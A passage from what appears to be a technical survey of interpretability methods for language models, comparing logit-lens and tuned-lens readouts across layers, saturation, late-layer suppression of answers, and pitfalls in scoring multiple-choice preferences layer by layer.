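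Neither test covered unstated intermediate concepts, where the Jacobian lens had its clearest advantage in Claude. GPT-2 may be too small to answer many questions that require an intermediate concept, which would make the comparison hard to run. The positive results come from much larger models. The smallest is Qwen3-8B, in which Yan and colleagues recovered intermediate concepts but did not compare the Jacobian lens with the logit lens. On a small model, a researcher would need to show that the Jacobian lens recovers known concepts before relying on the words it returns.

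## How the prediction changes from layer to layer

Decoding the hidden state after every layer gives a sequence of intermediate predictions, called the prediction trajectory. Researchers have measured when the top token stops changing, which words the early predictions contain, and how much the later layers contribute. The results depend heavily on the decoding method and on how researchers define each measure. In some tasks, the last few layers reverse the apparent preference at earlier layers.

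### When the top token stops changing

A prediction is saturated once its top token stays the same through all the remaining layers. The saturation layer is the first layer for which this holds:

$$s = \min\big\{\ell : \arg\max_w q_{\ell'}(w) = \arg\max_w q_L(w) \ \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell \big\}.$$

The final answer can rank first many layers before the prediction saturates. In *LayerSkip*, for example, the token "range" ranked first at layer 7 but did not saturate until at least layer 26.

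In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the definition to lower ranks. The second saturation layer is the one after which the token in second place no longer changes, and so on. In one example from the 48-layer GPT-2, "toy" held first place from layer 44, "ball" held second place from layer 45 and "ribbon" held third place from layer 46. The researchers applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text and kept those whose top prediction saturated within the first 85% of the layers. On average, the top five places settled in order, from first to fifth.

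This order is only a tendency. To measure it, Lioubashevski and colleagues compared every pair of ranks within a prediction and computed

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ counts the pairs that settled in the expected order and $D$ counts the rest, including pairs that settled at the same layer. The average was 0.187, which means that about 59% of pairs followed the order. In a GPT-2 with random weights that had never seen any text, the average was 0.082, lower but still above what shuffled data gave.

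The researchers propose that the model works through a series of separate tasks, choosing the top token first and then the runner-up. Given a hidden state, a simple classifier identified which of five such tasks the model had reached, with 91% accuracy compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also moved hidden states between positions. In one text, the prediction "artist" saturated at layer 25 at the word "wanted", but only at layer 40 at a nearby "the". In pairs like this, inserting a state from the first position into the second often made the second saturate immediately if the state came from after the first position's saturation layer, but almost never if it came from before.

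However, an inserted state that already ranks "artist" first might have this effect without any switch between tasks, since the later layers only need to preserve that ranking. The top token may also settle first simply because the gap between the highest and second-highest logits tends to be wider than the gaps further down, so updates of the same size keep reordering the lower ranks for longer. This would also apply to a random network, which has learned no tasks.

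### Early guesses of common words

*interpreting GPT* described the trajectory as a rough guess that later layers improve. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* measures this pattern, which it calls "guess-then-refine", by applying the tuned lens to Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers replaced about 80% of these common tokens, and nearly all the first-layer top tokens from outside the hundred most common. The paper suggests this happens because early layers have gathered little context, so a common word is the best guess.

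It is unclear whether this early preference for common words comes from the model or from the tuned lens. At the same layers, the logit lens mostly returns uncommon tokens, so a model that stopped there would not output "the". The researchers therefore checked the tuned lens for bias in two ways. The average probability the lens gave each token in early layers matched the average at the final layer, so it did not inflate common words overall. They also retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.

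Neither check settles the question. A readout that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average output would pass the first check perfectly, and its top token would always be a common word. The tuned lens can come close to doing this through its constant term. In the second check, the other common words kept their full weight. Output heads encode word frequency partly along shared directions, so a constant that raises "of" and "a" may well raise "the" too. Removing the constant would be a more direct test. The constant accounted for almost all of the tuned lens's early advantage in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the same is true of Pythia, most of the early guesses come from the readout.

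This also affects a second finding, about which words need more layers. In the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, when the model's output was a determiner such as "the", the tuned lens first ranked that token highest around layer 5 on average. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, this happened closer to layer 20. But a readout that returns "the" by default will be right at layer 5 whenever the model goes on to output "the", so an early match doesn't by itself show that the model had already settled on the word.

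The results on factual answers are harder to explain this way. For correct three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 in Pythia, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "York" is not a common word, so ranking it first must depend on the "New" before it. This is good evidence that tokens become readable earlier when they follow easily from their context.

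The layer at which a word settles depends on how settling is defined. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, used the logit lens on the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B and counted a word as settled when its rank had stayed the same for five layers. By this stricter rule, conjunctions settled around layer 22, determiners around layer 25 and proper nouns around layer 28. The order resembles the one in Pythia, but determiners settled near the end of the network, whereas in Pythia they settled near the start. Stopping the computation for each word at the layer where it settled gave the same answer as the full model 95.7% of the time but saved only 5.1% of the layers.

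### How much the later layers contribute

Researchers can also study depth without decoding anything, by skipping a layer and measuring what changes. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. If $u_l$ is the update that layer $l$ normally adds to the residual stream and $\bar{u}_l$ is its update when an earlier layer is missing, the effect of the missing layer is

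$$\frac{\| u_l - \bar{u}_l \|}{\| u_l \|}.$$

Each layer's effect was measured by skipping it and taking the largest change over all positions and problems, because a layer may matter only in rare cases. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed the updates made by later layers, whereas skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the model's prediction at the current position, and they seem to adjust that prediction largely independently of one another.

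The difference was sharper when the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. The second half of the network, apart from a few layers at the very top, had almost no effect on later tokens. This may help explain why early-exit models can fill in skipped states with copies and still write good text.

The logit lens's predictions also began to converge on the final output around the middle of the network. The lens alone cannot show whether the model is refining its prediction or changing the format that represents it, but the skipping experiments don't depend on the format.

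Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more layers on harder problems, whether they varied the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of steps in factual questions. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three measures to locate the layer where the network stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. One is the cosine between each layer's update and the residual stream, which is negative when the layer erases existing content and positive when it strengthens it. The other two use the logit lens. The table gives the results for the 64-layer base model on tests of everyday language, school mathematics and competition mathematics.

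| Sign of the transition | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates begin to strengthen the state | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| KL divergence from the output falls below half its maximum | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Overlap with the output's top five tokens exceeds 0.3 | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Each row changes little from the easiest task to the hardest. The transition also came at a similar fraction of the depth in small and large models, and it came no later in versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that this training helps models by letting them write more steps rather than by making them compute more deeply at each token.

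But the measures give different locations for the transition. The cosine measure places it about two-thirds of the way up the model, while the lens measures place it above 88%. The divergence measure can be erratic. For one reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, it placed the transition at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on AIME and layer 1 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens measures are somewhat unstable.

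These results can be consistent with the finding that predictable tokens become readable earlier. A hard mathematics problem contains many predictable tokens, and a measure that summarises a whole text can miss differences between individual tokens. A token can also rank first in the readout at an early layer while every later layer continues to change its probability.

Larger models seem to spread similar computation over more layers. Csordás and colleagues used linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a separate 1.5-billion-parameter one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. It therefore makes more sense to compare two models at half depth than at layer 20. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that late layers have a weak influence in most of the protein models it tested, as they do in text models, although in one of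 the protein models, ESM3, skipping layers in the first half also tended to have little effect.

### A letter count that the model does not use

The counting study introduced earlier, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered 1, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly, whatever the word.

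Yet linear probes could recover the right count. At the last token of the word, they were over 80% accurate in most layers, even though the test words were not in their training data. They could also recover the count on prompts that the model answered wrongly. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information seems not to reach that token.

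To find where the model goes wrong, the researchers applied the logit lens to about 100 wrongly answered prompts and tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer}).$$

The final layer widened this gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 points in Llama 3.2 3B. In a breakdown by component, the feed-forward block of Qwen's second-to-last layer added about 4 points, and the attention and feed-forward blocks of its last layer added 9 and 8 points. In Llama, nearly all the change came from the last feed-forward block. The researchers conclude that these blocks suppress the correct answer. They found the same pattern in instruction-tuned models and in models with up to 9 billion parameters.

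The evidence that the models fail to use the count is stronger than the evidence that they suppress it. Because the researchers selected prompts with wrong answers, the gap in favor of the wrong answer had to be positive at the end. It would start near zero if early readouts gave little probability to any digit, so a widening gap does not show that the right count was ever ahead in the readout. In Qwen, the last layers may raise the probability of "1" for every word, which would help on prompts where the answer is 1. Measuring the same blocks on correctly answered prompts would distinguish this general preference for "1" from suppression of the right count.

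### Instructions not to say a word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* gives a clearer example of late layers counteracting an earlier preference. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27), on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". Each prompt had a plain version and a version that told the model not to use that word. The probability the model assigns to the word in the plain version, $P_0$, measures how strongly it prefers that word.

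The model broke the rule more often when that leaning was strong. Over 40,000 sampled answers, it used the forbidden word in 5% of cases when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% when $P_0$ was at least 0.8. A logistic curve describes the trend:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.95 + 2.76 P_0)}}.$$

The trajectories compare failures, where the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word, with successes. Among prompts with $P_0$ of at least 0.8, there were 438 failures and 465 successes. Up to layer 21, the logit lens gave the word almost no probability in either group. Without the instruction, the word's probability rose in both groups from layer 22 to layer 27, to 0.94 and 0.93. With the instruction, it kept rising in failures, to 0.86, but in successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22. In successes, then, the last layers reversed a preference that had become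 readable only a few layers earlier.

The study's definition of failure explains part of the final difference between the groups, but not where they separate. The study also split the forbidden word's logit into contributions from each block. In failures, the feed-forward block at layer 27, the last layer, added 12.4 and attention subtracted 0.8. In successes, the feed-forward block added 9.7 and attention subtracted 1.2, so the layer still raised the word's logit by about 8.5. Since probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, the word's probability in successes probably fell because other words' logits rose more.

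Activation patching supports the finding that the reversal happens late. For 250 prompts, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the state from the plain version, one layer at a time. Up to layer 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, patching layer 24 or 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07, patching layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and patching layer 27 raised it by 0.38. The layer 27 result follows from the method, since replacing the final state replaces the output. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative because it shows that the last two layers could still undo most of the change when starting from a state computed without the instruction, presumably by attending to the instruction at other positions.

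In failures, patching lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15, at layer 24. On these prompts, the instruction had on average made the word more likely. Across the whole dataset, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. The model gave the word more attention than the "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so the popular explanation that it attends to the word and overlooks the "Do not" cannot explain why some prompts fail and others succeed.

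The top token can also change late without changing the answer's meaning. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 13B convert the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In layers 20 to 40, the logit lens showed pieces of the word in Latin letters, such as "ka" and "va", before the Devanagari characters appeared. A few late attention heads seem to control the script. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took the outputs of five heads from a run on Devanagari text and copied them in throughout the answer, which switched the model's Hindi from Latin letters to Devanagari every time. Measured by saturation, these predictions would settle only in the last layers, although the word was readable earlier.

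### Decoding from the difference between layers

Some decoding methods use the trajectory to choose a better token. In *DoLa* (2023), Chuang and colleagues compare the final prediction with one from an earlier layer $M$ and score each token by how much it has gained:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log q_L(w) - \log q_M(w).$$

For each token it generates, the method picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. It considers only tokens that are already fairly probable at the final layer. Otherwise, a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would be chosen over a sensible answer.

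Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. In this invented example, an earlier layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and "Canberra" 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. The probability of "Sydney" has grown by a factor of 1.1 and that of "Canberra" by a factor of 8, so the method selects "Canberra". The method is based on the idea that later layers add factual knowledge, and Chuang and colleagues reported that it made answers more truthful.

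When this works, it shows that correct answers tend to gain more than competing answers over the later layers. "Canberra" may have scored low at the earlier layer only because the head could not yet decode it, so the result does not show that the earlier layer held a false belief. The method also amplifies whatever change the later layers make. If they raise the score of the wrong digit in a counting problem, or of a word the user has forbidden, contrasting the layers is likely to make the error worse.

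Adding predictions from earlier layers can also raise accuracy. In *Tuning Language Models by Mixture-of-Depths Ensemble*, Luo and Specia (2024) train a small router to mix the logits of the last three layers, and a separate normalisation for each layer. On seven sets of arithmetic problems, this raised the average score of a strong fine-tuning method from 54.7% to 55.1% with Llama 2 7B and from 77.5% to 77.9% with Llama 3 8B. Including more layers helped on easy science questions but hurt on harder mathematics. Since both subtracting and adding an earlier prediction can raise accuracy, a gain from either method is weak evidence about what the intermediate prediction represents.

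The trajectory may also indicate how far to trust a token. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that when GPT-2's top token was wrong, the second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% if it settled only at the last layer. They did not check whether the second token's final probability would have predicted this equally well. Rathi did make such a comparison, and found that a score based on the trajectory ranked a correct prediction above an incorrect one 81.5% of the time, against 77.8% for the final probability. But that score uses the rank of the true next word, which is unknown while the model is generating text. A usable version would have to follow the model's own top token instead.

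## Measuring a preference between answers at each layer

A prediction trajectory covers the whole vocabulary, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model favours the right answer or a wrong one needs to compare only a few tokens. For a multiple-choice question, these are usually the letters A to D. The logit lens gives each letter a logit at every layer, and researchers can turn the four logits into a preference in several ways, which can give very different results for the same hidden state. All of these methods assume, often wrongly, that a letter's logit reflects how the model evaluates the corresponding answer.

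### Four measures

Let $z_\ell(x)$ be the logit of option $x$ at layer $\ell$, and $S$ the set of options.

The logit difference between options $a$ and $b$ at layer $\ell$ is $z_\ell(a) - z_\ell(b)$. With the logit lens, it equals $\langle u_a - u_b,\, N(h_\ell)\rangle$, the projection of the normalised hidden state onto one fixed direction. At the output, it equals the difference between the options' log-probabilities, so *Surrogate Fidelity* can compute it even for closed models that reveal only a few log-probabilities.

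Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference between two answers most, because a transformer computes its logits by adding up the contributions of its blocks. A block that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They warn that the difference can grow just because the wrong answer's logit fell, and advise checking each answer's logit separately.

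The restricted softmax turns the logits into shares that sum to 100% over the options alone:

$$R_\ell(x) = \frac{\exp z_\ell(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp z_\ell(y)}.$$

Rank is an option's place when the options are sorted by logit, with 1 for the highest. If four options are in random order, each has an expected rank of 2.5. An option's rank changes only when its logit passes another option's, so rank doesn't reflect shifts too small to change the order.

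Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, a study of sycophancy, introduced the decision score:

$$DS_\ell(x) = \frac{z_\ell(x) - \min_{y \in S} z_\ell(y)}{\max_{y \in S} z_\ell(y) - \min_{y \in S} z_\ell(y) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$ prevents division by zero. The highest option scores 1 and the lowest 0. Multiplying all four logits by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged. This is useful when a few very large entries in the hidden state make the normalisation shrink every gap, but it also discards the strength of the preference.

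A middle option's score depends on the weakest option's logit. If options A to D have logits of 14, 9, 8.5 and 8, B scores 0.17. If D's logit drops to 2, B's score rises to 0.58, although B's logit is no closer to A's. At chance, each option's mean score is 0.5, not 0.25, if the order is random and the two middle options lie halfway between the extremes on average.

### Two layers with the same decision score

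The following logits are invented. Options A to D have logits of 2.00, 1.98, 1.97 and 1.95 at an early layer, and 14, 9, 8.5 and 8 at a late one. At both layers, the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits add up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The total probability of the options is then

$$M_\ell = \frac{\sum_{x \in S} \exp z_\ell(x)}{\sum_{x \in S} \exp z_\ell(x) + e^{10}}.$$

| Measure | Early layer | Late layer |
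|---|---|---|
| Rank of A | 1 | 1 |
| Decision score of A | 1 | 1 |
| Logit difference between A and B | 0.02 | 5 |
| A's share of the restricted softmax | 25.6% | 98.7% |
| Total probability of the four options | 0.13% | 98.2% |
| Probability of A in the full vocabulary | 0.03% | 96.9% |

Rank and decision score are the same at both layers, but the early layer barely distinguishes the options and would almost never output any of them. The restricted softmax shows how weakly a layer distinguishes the options, but not how unlikely it is to output one. If the late layer's four logits were all 10 lower, A would still have 98.7% of the restricted softmax, while the options together would have only 0.25% of the total probability.

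A layer-by-layer plot therefore needs at least two quantities. The logit difference or the restricted softmax measures how strongly the readout favours one option over the others, and the total probability of the options shows whether it predicts any of them at all. Rank and decision score can be added but cannot replace either. The comparison can still be useful when the total is low, since Llama 2 13B chose well between exam answers at half depth despite a perplexity of 507. But with a low total, the model would not have given the favoured answer if it had stopped at that layer.

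*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports both the logit difference between two options and the difference between their full-vocabulary probabilities. The probability difference depends on both the strength of the preference and the two options' total probability, so a value near zero could mean that either is low. The choice of measure can also affect where a computation seems to happen. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL, the last word of a fact's subject looked more important by probability than by logit difference.

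In real models, the preference between answers can also change separately from their total probability. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, decoded the 32 layers of Olmo 7B Instruct as it answered multiple-choice questions. The chosen letter ended up with nearly all the probability when the prompt included three solved examples, but not when it had none, although accuracy was similar. The feed-forward blocks mainly raised all four letters together, while attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between them. The last layer raised the logits of all tokens without changing their probabilities, so a rise at that layer in a plot of raw logits would be meaningless.

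### The Hard Decision Layer

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) use rank to argue that models commit to an answer at one particular layer. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (questions that require combining facts), MMLU-Pro (a broad exam) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). The prompt ended with an opening bracket, so that the next token should be a letter.

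For each question, they took the letter that the model ranked first at the end and used the logit lens to find its rank among the four letters at every layer. They then averaged this rank over the questions. The hard decision layer is the one at which the average improves most. These are the results for CommonsenseQA:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it on | Final accuracy | Average rank, previous layer to this one |
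|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 2.42 to 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 2.54 to 1.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.97 to 1.36 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 2.45 to 1.73 |

Over all four datasets, accuracy before the jump was 23 to 32% in Qwen, Llama and Granite, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Mistral's accuracy ranged from 27 to 45%, so it was less clearly near chance. The paper describes its accuracy figures both as averages over all the layers before and after the jump and as values at the two neighbouring layers. If they are averages, a gradual rise could produce the same numbers. The ranks are better evidence of a sudden jump because they come from neighbouring layers.

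Any model would have such a layer. The average rank starts near 2.5 and must end at exactly 1, because it follows whichever letter wins at the end. Even if it improved by about 0.04 at every one of 36 layers, slight irregularities would make one step the largest. The share of the improvement that happens in that step is more informative. In Qwen, the jump covered 94 to 99% of the remaining distance to rank 1, depending on the dataset, compared with 54 to 68% in Mistral, 44 to 69% in Llama and 34 to 60% in Granite.

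The word "hard" therefore fits Qwen well and the other models only partly. However, the average would also decline gradually if each question settled abruptly but at a different layer. Measuring each question's saturation layer would show whether this happens in Llama and Granite.

The printed formula also conflicts with the verbal definition. It selects the layer that maximises $\bar r_\ell - \bar r_{\ell-1}$, where $\bar r_\ell$ is the average rank of the eventual answer at layer $\ell$. An improvement in rank makes this difference negative (1.01 − 2.42 = −1.41 in Qwen), so the formula would select the layer where the average rank worsens most. The reported results match the verbal definition, so the formula is probably a misprint and the quantity to maximise is $\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell$.

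Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal call the position fixed across datasets, but on SuperGPQA it moved from layer 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Granite's shift is small. Llama's is not, but Llama answered only 32% of those questions correctly, and the curve may have no dominant step when performance is that weak. Fine-tuning moved Llama's position on SuperGPQA back to layer 18 and left the position unchanged in the other seven comparisons.

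They conclude that the layer is a property of the architecture and not of training. The fine-tuning is weak evidence for this, because it made only one pass over 8,000 to 10,000 questions and adjusted the weights only through small added matrices. Wiegreffe and colleagues tracked the base version of Olmo 7B through its original training and found that its accuracy on a simple multiple-choice task rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 steps. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so at least the skill behind any such jump comes from training.

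The paper also notes that the jump came at a smaller fraction of the depth in larger models. But it tested one model from each of four developers, so differences other than size could explain this. The paper suggests removing the layers after the jump, up to 44% of Llama's layers, to save computation. This might work for Qwen, but Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 17 percentage points lower in those layers than at the end.

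### Choosing an answer or finding its letter

A model that has already selected "yellow" as the answer must still match "yellow" to option A, and the ranks of the letters would stay near chance until it did. The jump at the hard decision layer could therefore reflect either the choice of an answer or only the translation of that choice into a letter.

Wiegreffe and colleagues isolated the second step, symbol binding, with questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All their models could repeat the colour when asked for it directly, so errors on the multiple-choice version must come from the format. They then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that listed the same options in different orders. At each layer, they copied the hidden state at the last position from a prompt where B was correct into one where A was correct.

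In Olmo, copying the state switched the answer to B from layer 24 on, but the logit lens showed the largest increases for the chosen letter only at layers 26 and 29. The information that determined the answer was therefore present a few layers before the output head could decode it, and a hard decision layer found with the lens would be too late.

Labelling the options with the unusual letters Q, Z, R and X separated the steps further. The lens first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to Q, Z, R and X at layer 29. Patching in a state from such a prompt also produced the new letter decisively only from layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the correct option's position and layer 29 its label. Qwen2.5 1.5B switched similarly at layer 23.

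*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests this two-step account. Suppose the original prompt labels its options A to D and the first is correct, while a second prompt labels its options Q, Z, R and X and the third is correct. Transplanting only the position from the second prompt should make the model answer C, while transplanting the label should make it answer R. In Gemma 2, a trained method found directions that carried the position separately from the label. These directions appeared in the middle layers, at the correct option's label and then at the last token of the prompt.

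The model's choice may become readable before it reaches the last position. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B to identify the winning option from hidden states at several positions. In the middle layers, the probes already succeeded at the line break after the last option. To test what information the probes relied on, the researchers shuffled the labels without moving the option texts or retraining the probes. At the line break, the probes could still identify the winning text's place in the list, but no longer the correct letter. Close to the answer, in late layers, they identified the letter but not the place in the list.

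In patching experiments, the researchers first changed only the part of the hidden state that the probes read. This had almost no effect on the answer at the line break after the last option, and a large effect only at the opening bracket just before the answer. When they instead replaced the whole state at the line breaks after the affected options, matching options by their text, they recovered between 70 and 102% of the original answer's logit advantage. The earlier states therefore contain information that the answer depends on, but the model may not use it in the form of the "winner" that the probes read.

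All this makes it likely that the jump in letter ranks includes a good deal of translation. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal read only the last position, so they would have missed a choice made at an earlier one. Their test with Roman numerals also supports this. On QASC, Qwen's accuracy from layer 25 on was 70% with letters and 57% with Roman numerals, but its final accuracy was 72% and 77%. Final accuracy was at least as good with the unfamiliar labels, but the model's answers became readable later.

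### Which tokens stand for an answer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they score only the plain capital letters, while an intermediate layer might give more probability to "b", "second", "B)" or a word from the option itself. The four capitals would then have a low total probability and an almost arbitrary order, even if the readout clearly pointed to one option.

A space before the answer letter affects the measurement, because most tokenizers have separate tokens for "D" and " D" (indices 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1). *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two common set-ups on 15 models. In one, the prompt ends with a space after "Answer:" and the researcher scores the plain letters. In the other, the prompt ends at the colon and the researcher scores the letters with a leading space.

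The second set-up gave higher accuracy for every model on MMLU, usually by less than three percentage points, though the difference for Qwen2.5 72B on HellaSwag was over 11 points. It also changed the top model on MMLU from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen2.5 72B. Confidence under the restricted softmax also matched accuracy more closely, with the average gap in Gemma 3 4B falling from 7.4 to 1.7 points. Mixing the set-ups in a layer-wise study would be a worse mistake, because the study would then track tokens that the model is unlikely to output at that position.

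One remedy is to pool the variants of each option. If $V_x$ is the set of tokens that stand for option $x$, its combined logit is

$$z_\ell(x) = \log \sum_{v \in V_x} \exp z_\ell(v).$$

*Beyond Patching* sums probabilities in a similar way for questions with many right answers, such as any two-digit year after a given one. Each option needs the same kinds of variants, or the option with the longest list gains an advantage. Even with pooling, a readout that favours common words in early layers may raise the probability of "A" for reasons unrelated to the question, because "A" is also one of the most common English words.

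Answers longer than one token pose another problem. *Semantic Gravity Wells* scores them by their first token, which works only if the candidates start differently. "New York" and "New Orleans" would receive identical scores. The alternative is to feed each candidate to the model and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P_\ell(y) = \sum_i \log q_\ell(y_i \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

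This separates the two cities, but longer answers tend to score lower because every token adds a negative term. It also changes what the readout measures, because "New" is already in the model's input when it scores "York".

### Swapping labels and order

Models also favour certain letters regardless of the question. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Wiegreffe and colleagues found a fairly strong preference for A at layer 20, even on questions the model went on to answer correctly with B, C or D. A high score for A at that layer is therefore weak evidence that the model prefers the content of option A.

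Swapping the options can separate a layer's preference for a letter from its preference for an answer. Suppose the options are "yes" and "no", and at some layer the logit of A exceeds that of B by 1.5 when "yes" comes first and by 0.9 when "no" comes first. If the two preferences add, the preference for A is $(1.5 + 0.9)/2 = 1.2$ and the preference for "yes" is $(1.5 - 0.9)/2 = 0.3$. A researcher who used only the first order would have estimated the preference for "yes" at 1.5, which is five times too high.

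Wiegreffe and colleagues put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and average the accuracy, so a model that always outputs A scores 25%. Moving an answer's text changes both its position and its letter. To distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, researchers also have to shuffle the labels while leaving the texts in place, as Wong and colleagues did.

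Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe how Zhao and colleagues (2021) corrected for a model's bias towards certain labels. The method replaces the question with a placeholder such as "N/A", measures which labels the model still favours, and adjusts the scores to compensate. It raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. A researcher could run the same placeholder through the logit lens to estimate the label bias at every layer.

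### When the written answer differs

Even the model's final next-token probabilities may not match the answer it then writes. A chat model can begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, in which case the highest-scoring answer letter is only the most likely of several unlikely first tokens. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared that letter with the written answer in six chat models. On MMLU, the two differed in 51% of cases for Llama 2 7B, 13% for Llama 2 70B and 9 to 15% for three Mistral models.

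On survey questions about public issues, disagreement between the first-token choice and the written answer reached 66% in Llama 2 7B. Refusals explained much of this, but considerable disagreement remained after excluding them. The first-token choice was also easier to sway than the written answer. When the instructions included the sample answer "Answer: C", the highest-scoring letter in Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instructions asked it to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options. When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers were also more consistent than the first-token choices in five of the six models.

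The written answers were also usually more accurate, by about six percentage points on MMLU for Llama 2 7B, and *Look at the Text* (2024) reports the same tendency. These models are several generations old, and the mismatch was much smaller in the larger Llama, so it may be smaller in current models too. The total probability of the options at the last layer can help detect a mismatch, because it will be low if the model is about to write "Sure". A high total does not rule out a mismatch, since a model can write one letter and then give reasons for a different option. It is safer to let the model finish its answer and exclude the questions on which the letter and the text don't match before reading any earlier layer.

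## How user opinions and false examples change the layer-wise preference

A language model that answers a question correctly on its own may get it wrong when the user states a wrong opinion or the prompt contains mislabelled examples. Researchers have compared intermediate predictions with and without the misleading text to find the layer where they start to differ. This comparison can also help show whether the model works out the right answer and then suppresses it in later layers, or whether the misleading text stops the right answer from forming. If the model writes out its reasoning first, its answer might depend on what it writes.

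### Examples with false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets, with tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence or the topic of a news article. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples. In one version, all the labels were correct. In another, the researchers permuted them consistently, so that every sports article might be labelled "Business".

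With 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were false than when they were correct. The model was copying the pattern and not just making random errors, since on tasks with more than two labels it chose the permuted label about twice as often by the fortieth example as at the start.

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens. In early layers, accuracy was similar whether the prompt's labels were correct or false. The two accuracies diverged at what they call the critical layer, where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J this fell between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and in Llama 2 7B between layers 13 and 17. After the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with false ones. They call this overthinking, following Kaya and colleagues' work on image networks.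 The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy after they zeroed different parts of the network.

| Part of GPT-J removed | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All layers after 16 | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention after layer 16 | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feed-forward blocks after layer 16 | 38.0% | 65.8% |

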